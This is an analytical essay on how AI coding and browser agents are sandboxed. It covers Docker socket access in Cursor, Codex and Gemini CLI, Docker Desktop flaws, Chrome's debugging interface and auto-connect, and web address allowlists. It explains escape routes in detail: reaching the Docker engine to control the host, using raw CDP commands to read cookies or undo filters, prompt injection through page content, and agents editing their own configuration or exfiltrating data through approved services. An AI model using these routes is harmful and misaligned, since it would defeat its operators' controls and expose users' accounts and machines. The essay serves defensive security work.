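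By default, Cursor lets the agent read files outside the project without asking, and it did not add a mode to restrict this until October 2026. So for most users, the flaw mattered less for reading files than for changing them and running commands outside the sandbox. Those abilities are still serious, because an agent that can change a user's start-up files can affect every program the user runs later.

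Blocking Docker makes a sandbox less useful to developers who work with containers. In spring 2026, bdoyle0182, who manages Cursor for a company, reported in the Cursor forum thread *MacOS sandbox blocking Docker socket connection* that sandboxed agents on macOS couldn't connect to Docker even with the configuration that Cursor's documentation recommended. Without Docker, the user wrote, the sandbox was "pretty limited" for the company's developers. Cursor's staff reproduced the problem and suggested temporarily allowing all network access. The user refused, because a company can't reasonably open the whole network to every agent just so that some can use containers.

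The staff's explanation in another thread, *Cursor agent is unable to run terminal commands that connect to Docker containers*, shows why no narrower option was available. The macOS sandbox blocked local sockets even when the user had listed their paths, and the setting that allowed network access also allowed access to those sockets. A developer who wanted an agent to download packages from anywhere on the internet would therefore also have given it access to Docker, probably without realising it. These complaints concern a version older than 3.0.0, so for a while the sandbox blocked developers who openly asked for Docker even though the flaw that Pillar found gave agents another way to reach the Docker engine.

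Cursor's current *sandbox.json reference* has rules for internet domains and file paths but no separate rule for local sockets. Its example for a typical web project gives the agent write access to Docker's settings folder "for container operations". A reader could easily conclude that this permission is safe and ordinary, and the reference doesn't explain what an agent could do with control of the Docker engine.

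In the mode Cursor has recommended since May 2026, commands that need more than the sandbox allows go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether they may run without the user's approval. Many Docker commands presumably end up there. This is more convenient than a prompt for every container, and a classifier can at least consider what a command is meant to do, which the operating system can't. But Cursor acknowledges that the classifier makes mistakes, and a mistake about a Docker command could do serious damage.

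#### Codex

OpenAI argues that a power the user has deliberately granted isn't an escape. Any useful sandbox needs some way to make exceptions, and if each one counted as a vulnerability, only a product that nobody could configure would be secure. ai-jail arrived at the same rule when it made Docker opt-in.

OpenAI's current *Permissions* documentation describes profiles that set what Codex's commands can read, write and contact. Commands can't reach local sockets unless the profile lists them, and internet access is enabled separately. OpenAI calls socket access an "escape hatch" for tools such as Docker and tells users to use it sparingly. A company can also restrict which profiles its employees may choose. These controls are better than the arrangement described on Cursor's forum, where one permission covered both the internet and Docker.

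The argument has two weaknesses. First, the profiles are still in beta and don't combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If an old setting remains in a configuration file, Codex normally applies the older system, so a carefully written profile could have no effect. Second, the documentation says that listing a socket opens access to local services, but not that this particular service can give an agent control of most of the machine. A user who follows the instructions may therefore explicitly grant access without understanding the risk. The launch warning in ai-jail is better on this point because it states the consequence when the user takes the risk.

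OpenAI is stricter with its own use of Codex than with its customers' use. *Running Codex safely* says that the company requires Codex to stay inside a sandbox, without open-ended internet access. Codex can contact the destinations that OpenAI expects it to need, and unfamiliar ones require approval. The policy does let Codex interact with services on the local machine, which suggests that OpenAI's engineers also found it hard to work without them.

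#### Gemini CLI

Google's position rests on what its documentation tells users to expect, which leaves someone who picks an open profile little reason to complain that it is open. *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* explains that users have to turn sandboxing on, and that the default macOS profile, which has "permissive" in its name, limits where the agent can write but allows broad file reading and network access. Stricter profiles exist, and Google recommends the most restrictive one that still allows the work. The guide also says that sandboxing doesn't eliminate all risks.

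This is the weakest of the three answers, however. The default profile's one firm guarantee is that the agent can write only to the project folder, and access to the Docker engine breaks it. Users who read only that some risk remains won't know that a common program on their machine may remove the main restriction they wanted from the sandbox. The answer also resembles AkitaOnRails's earlier defence that the documentation mentioned the trade-off, which AkitaOnRails dropped within a day of receiving a clear report.

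The same guide recommends sharing the host's Docker socket in one situation, when Gemini CLI itself runs inside a container and has to start further containers as sandboxes. To do this, Gemini CLI needs access to the Docker engine on the host. The guide explains how to provide that access but includes no warning about what else it permits. The socket goes to the outer container rather than to the sandboxes that Gemini CLI starts, but the outer container then does little to protect the host from whatever runs inside it.

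The three companies' answers differ partly because their products promised different things, so the difference doesn't show that only Cursor behaved responsibly. OpenAI's rule is good as long as the permission is specific and the user knows what it grants. Google could easily meet the same standard by blocking the socket in its default profile or by naming Docker as an exception to the limit on writing. For now, a company whose developers use all three tools can't assume that "sandboxed" means the same thing in each.

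### When nobody chose to share the engine

In August 2025 Docker disclosed CVE-2025-9074, a flaw that left an interface open without anyone having opened it, contrary to the assumption behind arguments about configuration. The flaw affected Docker Desktop, the company's application for Windows and macOS, which runs the engine inside a virtual machine.

A flaw in Docker Desktop meant that a malicious container could reach the engine and start further containers "without requiring the Docker socket to be mounted", according to a Docker notice quoted in The Hacker News' *Container Escape Vulnerability* (2025). This could expose the user's files on the host. The engine accepted commands from containers over an internal network without checking who had sent them, a flaw named in the title of MITRE's official record, *Docker Desktop allows unauthenticated access to Docker Engine API from containers*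 (2025). Docker fixed it in version 4.44.3.

Better settings would not have protected users. According to *CVE-2025-9074*, an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the flaw was present whether or not the user exposed the engine on a local network address. Enhanced Container Isolation, a stricter mode that Docker sells to companies, did not prevent it either. In some Windows set-ups, a container could access the host's drive with the permissions of the user running Docker Desktop. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, compared with 7.7 for Cursor's, which makes sense because the user only had to run a malicious container to be exposed.

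Docker's own documentation had already described this kind of problem. It warns administrators who expose the engine over a network that blocking other machines with a firewall may not be enough, because containers on the same machine can often still connect, which easily leads to privilege escalation. The warning was meant for people who had deliberately opened the interface, but Docker Desktop had in effect opened it for everyone.

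The flaw matters for agents because containers are a popular way to sandbox them. Gemini CLI, for example, can run its agent in a Docker container, an option Google describes as complete process isolation. On an unpatched copy of Docker Desktop, an agent in such a container could have reached the engine that was supposed to confine it. When Docker filed the record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a proof of concept but no known attacks.

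A smaller flaw from 2026 shows how hard it is for administrators to enforce a ban on sharing the socket. Enhanced Container Isolation includes a rule that stops users from passing the socket into a container. Docker Desktop's check looked for such requests in only one place and missed a second way of making them, so it fell short of complete mediation. GCVE's *GHSA-3f9v-226v-2qc9* (2026), the advisory for this flaw, says that a container could therefore obtain full access to the engine, and possibly the user's passwords for container image registries.

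A developer can avoid depending on such rules by keeping the agent away from their own Docker engine. Docker now offers sandboxes for AI agents that run in small virtual machines and, Docker says, have no direct path to the engine on the host. But these sandboxes can still connect the agent to another privileged helper. If the developer uses an SSH agent (a program, unrelated to AI, that holds login keys for other computers), Docker's sandbox forwards the SSH agent's socket. The keys stay on the host, where the AI agent can't copy them, but the AI agent can have the SSH agent use them to produce the signature that a server checks before letting the developer log in.

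## Chrome's remote debugging interface

A browser is an even more powerful helper than an SSH agent because it holds the logins for nearly everything its user does online. A program that controls the browser can act as the user on any site where they are logged in, without learning their passwords. Google built CDP, Chrome's interface for this kind of control, for developer tools and test scripts. Since early 2025, Google has tried to make CDP harder for thieves to misuse and easier for AI agents to use, and these aims often conflict.

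### What a connected program can do

Much of today's browser automation runs on CDP. Puppeteer and Playwright, two libraries for testing websites, use it to connect to Chrome, as do the MCP servers that give agents a browser. Google offers one such server in its toolkit Chrome DevTools for agents. According to Chrome for Developers' *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026), a coding agent can use the toolkit to test a web application it has just written, for example by viewing it on a simulated phone or looking for memory leaks.

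The connection gives a program far more access than these jobs require. *When your user is an AI agent* explains that the program can read every cookie in the browser, including those that websites hide from scripts on their own pages. It can attach to any open tab, read the page as the logged-in user sees it and run its own scripts there. It can also open new pages, fill in forms and intercept traffic between the browser and a website. The Chrome DevTools team warns in its disclaimer for the toolkit that connected programs can "inspect, debug, and modify any data in the browser".

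Login cookies are the most obvious thing to steal, because someone who copies one can often use the account from another computer without the password or the code sent to the user's phone. A program can also do harm without taking anything out of the browser. If it runs a script in a logged-in banking page, the script can send the bank a request from the customer's usual browser, which gives the bank little reason to be suspicious.

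Since version 63, Chrome has let several debugging programs work on the same tab at once. Chrome for Developers describes this as a fix for the most popular complaint about its developer tools. A developer who has the tools open on a page therefore can't assume they are the only program attached to it.

### Why the port asks for no password

When Chrome starts with remote debugging switched on, it opens a port, a numbered connection point where other programs can send it instructions. The full address contains a long random identifier, but this does not work as a password because any program on the machine can request the address from Chrome.

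Google's designers assumed that any program connecting to the interface would be a trusted tool run by the user. A password would have added little in that situation, because the tool would have had to store it, and any other program in the same account could probably have read it. The main safeguard was that remote debugging is off by default.

The web's security rules don't restrict a CDP client. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading the user's data on another, so a recipe site can't read the webmail in the next tab. A site can loosen this rule for chosen partners through CORS, and can limit which scripts run on its pages through a content security policy. Chrome applies these rules to web pages, but a CDP client sends its commands to the browser itself. CORS therefore has no effect on a request for all the browser's cookies, and a content security policy doesn't stop scripts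 that arrive through the debugger.

This is a problem for agents but not for test scripts. The recipe site still can't read the webmail, but it can contain text telling an agent to read it, and the agent has the authority to do so. An agent that follows the injected instructions becomes a confused deputy between two sites that the browser was keeping apart.

### Contexts and profiles

Developers can use either of two features to limit what an agent can reach in the browser, but the weaker one is easy to overestimate.

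A browser context works much like an incognito window. Each context has its own cookies and site data, so a single browser can be logged in to the same site as two different people. The Chrome DevTools for agents team added contexts for this purpose, since testing a chat application takes two users. But all the contexts share one browser process. A CDP client connected to that browser can list and attach to the tabs in every context, so contexts aren't a security boundary against that client.

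A separate profile gives much stronger protection if it has its own data directory, the folder where Chrome keeps cookies, saved passwords and history. Starting Chrome with a different data directory creates a second browser process with its own data and encryption keys. A client connected to the second browser can't use that connection to reach the first. Switching between "Work" and "Personal" in Chrome's menu doesn't give the same protection, because those profiles normally share a directory.

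Suppose an employee has the company's payroll system open and asks an agent to compare office chair prices. If the agent works in a new context of the same browser, a malicious shop page could trick it into attaching to the payroll tab. A separate browser with its own data directory would have no payroll tab for the agent to attach to.

*When your user is an AI agent* slightly overstates the separation by saying that nothing about such a debugging session can read from the user's real profile. The CDP connection can't, but both browsers usually run under the same account, so an agent with an unrestricted shell may have other ways to reach the real profile's files. The separation works best when a sandbox also blocks the agent's access to those files.

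By default, Google's toolkit uses a separate data directory and keeps it between sessions. If a user signs in to a company dashboard in the agent's browser on Monday, the agent may still be signed in on Thursday, when it is working on something unrelated. The toolkit can instead create a temporary directory and delete it when the browser closes, according to the configuration guide on Chrome for Developers. Someone then has to sign in again every session.

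### Chrome 136 and the cookie thieves

Using a separate data directory for debugging was only good practice until 2025, when Google made it compulsory. Google was responding to ordinary criminals rather than AI agents.

*Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) reports that Google introduced App-Bound Encryption in 2024 to protect Chrome's cookies and saved credentials from other programs on the same computer. Google saw a substantial drop in this kind of account hijacking. As thieves adapted, it saw more of them taking cookies through remote debugging, a technique discussed publicly since 2018.

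The technique got around the encryption because Chrome has to decrypt its cookies to use them. Malware that could debug the browser didn't need the key, since it could get the decrypted cookies from Chrome. Hardy's compiler overwrote a billing file in much the same way, using a permission that its user lacked.

From version 136, Chrome ignores the start-up switches for remote debugging if they apply to the default data directory. Developers who want to use the switches must choose another directory, which has a different encryption key. Without the different key, a thief could copy the victim's files into a new directory and debug the copy. Google kept the old behaviour in Chrome for Testing, an edition made for automation, where nobody should be keeping real accounts.

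Where App-Bound Encryption is working, a debugging connection probably gives even an agent with full shell access something it didn't already have. This weakens the argument in the first section that such an agent gains little from a browser connection because it can already read the browser's files. Malware can read those files too, yet thieves turned to the debugger after Google improved the encryption. It is hard to say how much the agent gains. Harris says the aim is to make attacks harder, not impossible.

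The rule also can't protect people who find the second browser inconvenient without their accounts and sign in to their email and bank there, because that recreates the original problem in a new folder.

### Chrome 144 and the user's own browser

The second browser was inconvenient for developers because many faults appear only after a user logs in or at the end of a long series of steps, such as a checkout. Company dashboards often require single sign-on and access to a private network, and agents that try to sign in by themselves often fail.

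In December 2025 Google announced auto-connect, a feature that lets agents use the browser a developer already has open, including its default profile. Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) introduces the feature, which arrived with Chrome 144. A developer who spots a failed network request can select it in the developer tools and ask the agent to investigate it.

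Google built several safeguards into auto-connect. Remote debugging stays off until the user enables it on a settings page in Chrome. Each time the agent's MCP server requests a debugging session, Chrome shows a dialog asking the user to allow or refuse it. During the session, a banner across the top of the browser shows that automated software is controlling it. The approval expires when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts, and there is no button to approve all future requests.

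Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*, published on Chrome for Developers, warns that the agent gets access to all the data in the profile, including open tabs and cookies. It advises using auto-connect only with trusted agents.

The same guide promotes auto-connect as a way for an agent to "bypass sandbox limitations". "Sandbox" here refers to the separate browser that the toolkit normally opens, but auto-connect may also let an agent bypass the sandbox around its shell, which Google probably didn't mean. Codex, for example, runs MCP servers outside its sandbox, so an agent whose shell can't reach the internet could still visit websites as the user, through the user's browser. The browser, like the Docker engine, was running before the agent started and doesn't inherit the agent's limits.

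Some agents can't use auto-connect because they run in an isolated environment. For these, Chrome for Developers' *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* suggests starting Chrome manually with a debugging port. The rule from Chrome 136 then applies, so the browser must have its own data directory. Unlike auto-connect, this route doesn't use the user's real accounts or ask for consent to each connection. That is a sensible trade as long as the user doesn't log in to important accounts in this browser.

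### The dispute over remembered approvals

Some users want Chrome to remember their approval across restarts, because a developer who restarts the browser or the agent several times a day has to answer the same question each time. There is a request for this on the toolkit's public issue tracker, and *When your user is an AI agent* quotes the Chrome team's reply that any simple way of doing it would also make the user's Chrome data easily accessible to every program on the machine.

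The discussion has produced three options, and each has a weakness that supports the Chrome team's position:

- **A checkbox to remember the choice.** Chrome would have to recognise the approved program when it came back, but CDP has no way for a program to prove its identity. Malware could pose as the agent's server.
- **A start-up option that approves connections in advance.** Any program able to start Chrome could use it, which would bring back the situation before Chrome 136.
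- **A token, or secret string, that the agent's server presents instead of waiting for a click.** The server would have to store the token, and other programs in the user's account could probably read it.

The token looks like the most promising of these. An operating system can sometimes allow only one particular program to read a secret. However, many MCP servers are scripts, and the operating system may be unable to distinguish one script from another run by the same interpreter.

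The users' complaint deserves some weight too, because developers who tire of a security prompt tend to look for a way to remove it. Mozilla saw this with an older feature that connects Firefox's developer tools to a phone. In *Add pref to bypass devtool's prompt on remote connection*, ochameau complained that "you quickly get tired" of accepting each new connection, and Firefox 26 added a setting to skip the prompt on developer builds. Years later, in *Allow user to disable connection prompts on device in USB runtime page*, jdescottes proposed a more convenient control for silencing the prompts, and Firefox 65 included it.

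Those decisions were easier to defend than a similar one would be for Chrome. A phone that a developer keeps for testing may hold nothing of value, while auto-connect exists to give agents access to the browser people use for banking. Frequent prompts lose some of their effect, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. But Chrome asks once per connection instead of once per action, so users should tire of the prompts more slowly. Anyone who finds the dialog too annoying can use the separate browser instead.

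Google has not changed its position so far. The December edition of Chrome for Developers' *New in DevTools* (2026), which covers Chrome 157 and 158, lists many additions for agents, but remembering approvals is not among them.

Google did reverse a related restriction on browser extensions, which can also use Chrome's debugging interface from inside the browser. Cubbins (2026), in *Google rolls back strict Chrome 155 extension restrictions following feedback*, reports that the new policy in Chrome 155 broke extensions that companies relied on, and that Google withdrew it after the companies objected. Companies had built products on the interface as it was, so any later restriction is disruptive.

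### What the consent dialog leaves open

The dialog is good at stopping programs from connecting silently. Malware cannot connect while the user is asleep, because nobody is there to approve the request, and during the day the user can see the request. This is a big improvement on an open port, but it depends on the user noticing an unexpected request. Someone who has just started an agent might approve a request from a different program without thinking.

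This safeguard also depends on a person clicking the dialog. *When your user is an AI agent* says that an agent or script can't switch on remote debugging by itself, which seems right for an agent that has only a shell and an MCP server. But some agents operate the whole desktop with a virtual mouse and keyboard, and can press the button themselves. The dialog is a much weaker barrier to these agents, so their operators shouldn't rely on it.

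Clicking "Allow" in the dialog gives the agent access to the user's whole profile. In one of Google's own examples, an agent has to find out why a label doesn't appear on a chart in a company dashboard. A user who gives permission for this small job also lets the agent read their email and post from their social media accounts. Chrome doesn't ask again when the agent moves from the dashboard to the email.

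Prompt injection therefore remains a serious risk after approval. Even a user who was right to trust the agent may have no control over what it reads. If the dashboard displays customer comments, one of them could contain instructions, and the agent would read them while it has access to every account in the browser.

The banner offers limited protection because it shows that automation is under way but not which tab the agent is using or what it has read. A user watching the screen may notice a strange click but would not see the agent reading cookies in the background. The post compares auto-connect to sharing a screen with a colleague, but acknowledges that the comparison fails for sessions that run overnight without supervision. The comparison also understates the agent's access, because a colleague watching a shared screen sees only what the user chooses to show.

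Google has more detailed defences for agents that browse in Chrome. One is a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's request. This model doesn't see the web page, so text on the page can't influence it. Other defences try to detect prompt injections or restrict which sites the agent can interact with. These safeguards keep working after the session begins, when the consent dialog is no longer useful.

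Operators can also restrict what the toolkit lets an agent do. They can set it to hide sensitive parts of network traffic from the agent or give it a list of web addresses the agent may visit. The October 2026 edition of Chrome for Developers' *New in DevTools* (2026) describes a new option that lets agents inspect pages without running scripts in them. This removes a very flexible tool, but the agent can still read pages and click on things. These restrictions apply to the toolkit and not to CDP, so they don't restrict an agent that can open its own connection to the debugging port.

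### Firefox's Remote Agent

Firefox's Remote Agent gives a connected program similar powers and also requires no password. Mozilla thinks a browser can do little against an attacker who can already run programs on the computer, while Google changed Chrome 136 specifically to make such attacks harder. Google's view suits sandboxed agents better, because Mozilla's assumes the attacker can already get the browser's data.

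Firefox is stricter in some ways, since nobody can switch on the Remote Agent in a browser that is already running, so an agent can't join an existing session as it can with Chrome's auto-connect. Once the Remote Agent is on, though, Firefox shows no dialog for each connection, and Mozilla describes no rule like Chrome 136's to keep it away from the everyday profile. If someone enables it in that profile, any local program that can reach the port can use their logins until they close the browser.

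By default, the Remote Agent also refuses any connection with an Origin header, which browsers attach when a web page tries to open this kind of connection. It accepts only connections addressed to the local machine by name or IP address. These checks are meant to block malicious web pages, the same threat that led Docker to move its daemon to a Unix socket. They don't distinguish an agent from a developer's test program, since neither is a web page.

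A program connected to Firefox can normally work only with the contents of browser tabs. To reach Firefox's internals, and through them the computer, it needs a second permission, which the user must give when starting the browser. Mozilla advises granting this only when absolutely necessary. Requiring the second permission keeps an agent's browser connection from becoming control of the machine, as it did in OpenAI's training task with the root browser. It doesn't protect the user's online accounts, because the agent can reach those through the tabs.

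The connection isn't encrypted either, so Mozilla considers it acceptable in an isolated test environment but not on an untrusted network. Mozilla lists two security reviews, from November 2019 and April 2022, both before developers commonly connected language models to their browsers.

### A proposal for permissions in the protocol

Firefox's Remote Agent uses WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that the W3C, the web's main standards body, is developing for all browsers. The June working draft, *WebDriver BiDi* (2026), has one editor from Mozilla and two from Google. In November 2026, Google engineers proposed adding AI agent permissions to the protocol, which would cover much of what Chrome's dialog does not address.

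According to a Neowin report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), the plan would give an agent restricted access at first and require it to request permission for particular sites and kinds of action, such as clicking or typing. The user or the browser would decide whether to grant each request. For example, a user could let an agent look for products on a shopping site but keep it off the external site that handles payment. The user could also interrupt a task or withdraw a permission halfway through, and the browser could mark the tabs that an agent controls. Running scripts would also need permission, according to Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026).

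This suits agents much better than a single question at the start. An agent fixing a chart would have no permission to access the user's email, so an injected instruction to read it would fail even if the agent obeyed. The check would also run inside the browser, which handles every request from a connected program, so an agent couldn't avoid it just by choosing a different toolkit. An agent could still avoid the check by connecting through CDP if Chrome kept offering that interface without the same rules.

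The proposal is a prototype, and Google hasn't decided whether to put it into Chrome. More frequent permission requests would annoy the users who already object to one dialog per connection, unless the browser answered most of them itself. The permissions also don't account for what a button does, so an agent allowed to click on a site could still press "Delete".

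## Web address filters in browser automation tools

Permissions for particular sites and kinds of action are still a prototype, so operators who want to limit an agent's browsing mostly rely on lists of web addresses. An allowlist names the only addresses the agent may visit, while a blocklist names those it may not. For example, a company might use an allowlist to restrict a testing agent to its staging site, a private copy of its website for trying out changes.

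A list of allowed web addresses keeps the agent away from untrusted pages, which may contain injected instructions. It should also stop a tricked agent from sending data to an attacker. This is harder because every request sends at least the address, which can itself contain private data.

The program that compares each request with the list can be the automation tool that the agent calls, the browser itself, or a network proxy, which is a separate program that relays traffic to the internet. A check in the tool is usually the easiest to set up, but also the easiest for an agent to get around.

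### The lists in Chrome DevTools MCP and Playwright MCP

An operator can start Chrome DevTools MCP, the MCP server in Google's toolkit, with an allowlist or a blocklist of web addresses, but not both. Either list covers the pages the browser opens and the images, scripts and other files those pages load. The server also disconnects from any open tab with a forbidden address, so an agent that joins a browser with a forbidden payroll page already open can't use the server to read that page.

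The Chrome DevTools MCP project limits these promises in its security policy, warning that the lists are "not a complete network sandbox" and apply only to the parts of the browser that the server is attached to, and only while it is attached. Anyone who needs a full sandbox should use a separate mechanism in the operating system or a virtual machine. When the developers added this warning, they also changed the description of both lists from restricting "network access" to restricting the "browser's network access". This correction is useful because an agent with a shell can often download a page without opening the browser.

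Playwright MCP has similar lists of origins. An origin is the protocol, host name and port in a web address, which together identify a site. Playwright's *Configuration* describes the lists as "convenience defenses to catch unintended access, not a security boundary". The lists don't affect redirects, where a site sends the browser to another address, and the developers acknowledge that someone could deliberately work around them. For real isolation, they tell users to rely on the permissions of the application that runs the agent.

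An earlier Playwright page, *Networking and Security*, was more confusing than the current wording. It told people never to browse untrusted content with Playwright MCP, because a page could break out of the browser and run code on their machine. It then suggested using the lists "to ensure that your agent only accesses trusted content", which they can't do because they don't affect redirects.

Neither project presents its list as a security boundary. This seems fair, because the lists are still useful against mistakes. A list will usually stop an agent that follows the wrong link or misreads its task, because that agent isn't trying to get around it.

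The operator sets these lists when starting the server, often in the configuration file of the application that runs the agent. An agent that can edit this file could change the lists for its next session. ai-jail had the same weakness when it let a file in the project folder switch Docker on.

### The Kitesurf test

A filter can also fail because it doesn't work with the rest of the set-up, so somebody removes it. Classmethod's *I tried to use the Chrome DevTools MCP URL allowlist* (2026), a post on the Japanese IT company's developer blog, describes a case from August involving Kitesurf, a browser for AI agents from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, Kitesurf needs three to seven times less processor time and memory than Chromium for common agent tasks. It supports CDP, so existing tools can connect to it.

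The tester wanted Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to open a staging site through Chrome DevTools MCP. A setup with Chrome for Testing already used the allowlist to keep the agent on that site. The connection to Kitesurf succeeded, but the first page operation produced an error. The allowlist requires Chrome 149 or later, and Kitesurf reported version 145.

The tester then removed the allowlist and tried again. This time the agent could open a form on the site and take screenshots. To limit the risk, the tester had reduced the available operations to listing, opening and closing pages, capturing their structure, and taking screenshots. The log contained no visits to addresses outside the permitted site.

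The clean log is weak evidence, because the agent had a simple task on the company's own site and no one was trying to mislead it. Removing the other operations stopped the agent from clicking and typing, but it could still open any address. A log also shows a forbidden visit only after it has happened. Classmethod concludes that this approach might be enough for a staging site without sensitive information, but production sites and admin panels need a control that blocks forbidden visits before they happen.

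Chrome DevTools MCP was right to stop with an error when it couldn't enforce the list. If it had ignored the list and carried on, the tester might have believed that the limit still applied. But the error also made the safeguard look like the cause of the fault, and deleting the list was the quickest fix. A less careful user might have deleted it and forgotten about it.

Google supports the server only with Google Chrome and Chrome for Testing, but Cloudflare publishes an example configuration for using the server with Kitesurf. The example sets no allowlist, so a developer who copies it gets a working browser with no limit on which sites the agent can visit, and never sees the error that alerted the tester.

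After launching Kitesurf, Cloudflare added its own host filter to Browser Run, the hosted browser service that includes Kitesurf. Operators can list the permitted host names when they start a session, and the service restricts the browser's web requests to those hosts. The filter applies regardless of which automation tool the agent uses. Cloudflare didn't say in its announcement whether the filter works in Kitesurf.

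Hosted browsers differ in how much traffic their allowlists cover. Browserbase's *Allowed Domains* describes an experimental allowlist that checks only the address of the main page, not those of embedded frames, images, scripts or background requests. This may keep an agent on its task, but a page on an approved site can still exchange data with any other site.

### Fixed actions and raw commands

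Automation tools also differ in how much they let the model control directly. Osmani explains in *Give your AI eyes* that an agent using Chrome DevTools MCP chooses from high-level actions, such as opening a page or listing the browser's console messages. The server translates each action into CDP commands. Since the model doesn't write these commands, the server's developers can add a check to each action.

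Other tools pass the model's own CDP commands to the browser. According to Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026), raw CDP offers the most control possible over the browser, including functions that the usual automation libraries lack, and uses fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) because the model can work with the protocol's messages directly.

Nous Research's *Browser Automation* explains that the model in its Hermes agent controls the browser by writing short Python programs, which can include any CDP command. Hermes refuses requests for some addresses, such as a cloud server's metadata service, which can hand out the server's credentials. But it checks the addresses that the model writes, so it misses a page that redirects to the metadata service. More generally, a check can't determine everything a program will do from its code alone.

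Hermes offers this browser only in sessions where the agent also has a terminal, because the Python code runs on the user's machine. An operator who wants an agent to browse but not run programs therefore has no option.

Raw commands would undermine the filter even if the address list were perfect. A tool that filters through CDP has to tell the browser which requests to block. Chrome DevTools MCP probably works this way, since its lists apply only while the server is attached. But CDP gives programs no way to prove their identity, so the browser can't stop other programs from changing the filter. An agent that can send its own commands has the same powers as the tool, and may be able to undo the filter or work in a part of the browser that the filter doesn't cover.

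Such a filter fails Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof. Fixed actions avoid the problem only if none of them is too flexible and the agent has no other route to the debugging port. Counting the actions is a poor way to judge whether any is too flexible. Chrome for Developers describes a "slim" mode for Google's server with three tools, but one of them can run scripts in web pages, making it more flexible than most of the tools the mode removes.

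Cloudflare's *Browser* describes a design that combines raw CDP commands with a filter. The model writes code that sends the commands to a hosted browser, but the application's developer decides which host names the browser may contact. The code runs in an isolated environment without network access, so it can reach the internet only through the browser. Cloudflare also refuses certain commands, such as those that shut down the browser and those that could be used to get a refused command past the check.

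This is much stronger than a filter that the agent can reconfigure, though it depends on Cloudflare having thought of every dangerous command. The host list also doesn't apply to private addresses that developers give the browser, for example to show the agent a website it is building. The model may be allowed to choose what such an address leads to, so Cloudflare tells developers to restrict the choices.

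### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

A browser can enforce its own checks without relying on an automation tool. Google announced such a check, Agent Origin Sets, for Chrome's built-in Gemini agent in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that agents need to work across sites, for example to collect ingredients from one and fill a shopping cart on another. The sets are meant to limit which sites a compromised agent could carry data between.

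For each task, Chrome is supposed to keep two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from both sets, but may click and type only on pages from the second. In the shopping example, the recipe site could be in the first set and the shop in the second. The user's email would be in neither, so Chrome wouldn't send its contents to the model. Chrome also doesn't show the model embedded frames, such as advertisements, that come from unrelated origins.

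The model that plans the task can propose new origins but can't add them itself. A separate "gating function" decides whether each one is relevant. Like the model that checks the agent's actions, it doesn't see the content of web pages. Chrome also runs a check when a page moves to a new origin by itself, which Playwright's list doesn't cover. Another rule lets the model write only addresses that are known and public, because a made-up address could contain the user's private data.

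The first release was simpler than this design. According to Parker, it tracked only origins where the agent could both read and act, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks. It therefore could not let an agent read a site without also letting it post there.

The full design would still depend partly on a model, because a variant of the model that checks the agent's actions judges whether a new origin is relevant. Google (2026) tells developers of browser agents that nobody can guarantee safety inside a language model, and recommends adding limits that behave the same way every time. Origin Sets only partly follow this advice, because Chrome can enforce the sets reliably but a model helps decide what goes into them. A relevant site can also be unsafe. For example, if a shop publishes customer reviews, an agent that can type there could post private information in one.

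About two months after Google's announcement, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested whether a malicious page could use the AI agents in seven browsers to get data from another site (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They demonstrated a complete attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. In Chrome with Gemini, they found the preconditions for such an attack but did not carry it out, so Chrome's usual separation between sites might not have protected the user if a prompt injection had succeeded.

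The tests took place in January and February 2026, so they may not reflect how Chrome works now. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits its agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", and that a company's access rules for an employee also apply to agents acting for that employee. Berschadski gives no figures on how often the origin limit stops an attack.

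Google describes Origin Sets as a protection for Chrome's own agent. Operators of other agents that connect through CDP can't rely on them. No check inside the browser can control what an agent downloads through its shell.

### Filters outside the browser

The developers of Chrome DevTools MCP recommend that operators put the filter outside both the tool and the browser. An agent that fully controls a browser still can't use CDP to change a rule on another machine. An outside filter can also cover the shell and any other program the agent starts.

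Chrome DevTools MCP and Playwright MCP both have a setting that sends the browser's traffic through a proxy. By itself, this setting only selects the browser's route, and Playwright lets operators exempt some domains from the proxy. The proxy becomes a limit the browser can't bypass once the operator closes every other route to the internet.

Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code, has a filter that intercepts outbound connections and checks them against the operator's list. Vercel (2026) explains that the code runs in a virtual machine, while the filter runs on the host computer, where the code can't modify or disable it. The company assumes that the code is hostile and has full control of the virtual machine.

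Sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default, so the operator has to set this list. Vercel also lets the operator's software change it during a session, for example to allow downloads at first and then block them before the agent starts. The operator therefore has to prevent the agent from changing the list.

A filter outside the browser usually has less information about each request than the browser does. When Vercel introduced its filter, it read the host name at the start of an encrypted connection. The host name identifies the site but doesn't show whether a request is reading a page or uploading a file. A browser can tell the difference because it handles the request before encrypting it.

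An outside filter may also not cover all of an agent's tools. GitHub limits its Copilot coding agent's internet access with a firewall whose rules administrators control. The firewall covers programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not MCP servers, including the one that operates its browser. A separate default limits the browser to pages hosted within Copilot's own environment. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that customers shouldn't consider it a comprehensive security solution.

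Even a filter that works correctly has to let some traffic through. GitHub's default list includes many software package services because coding agents need them. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents turned a package service into a message board, so an approved service can become a channel that the operator never intended.

In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel's filter that could let agents send data outside approved networks. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment.

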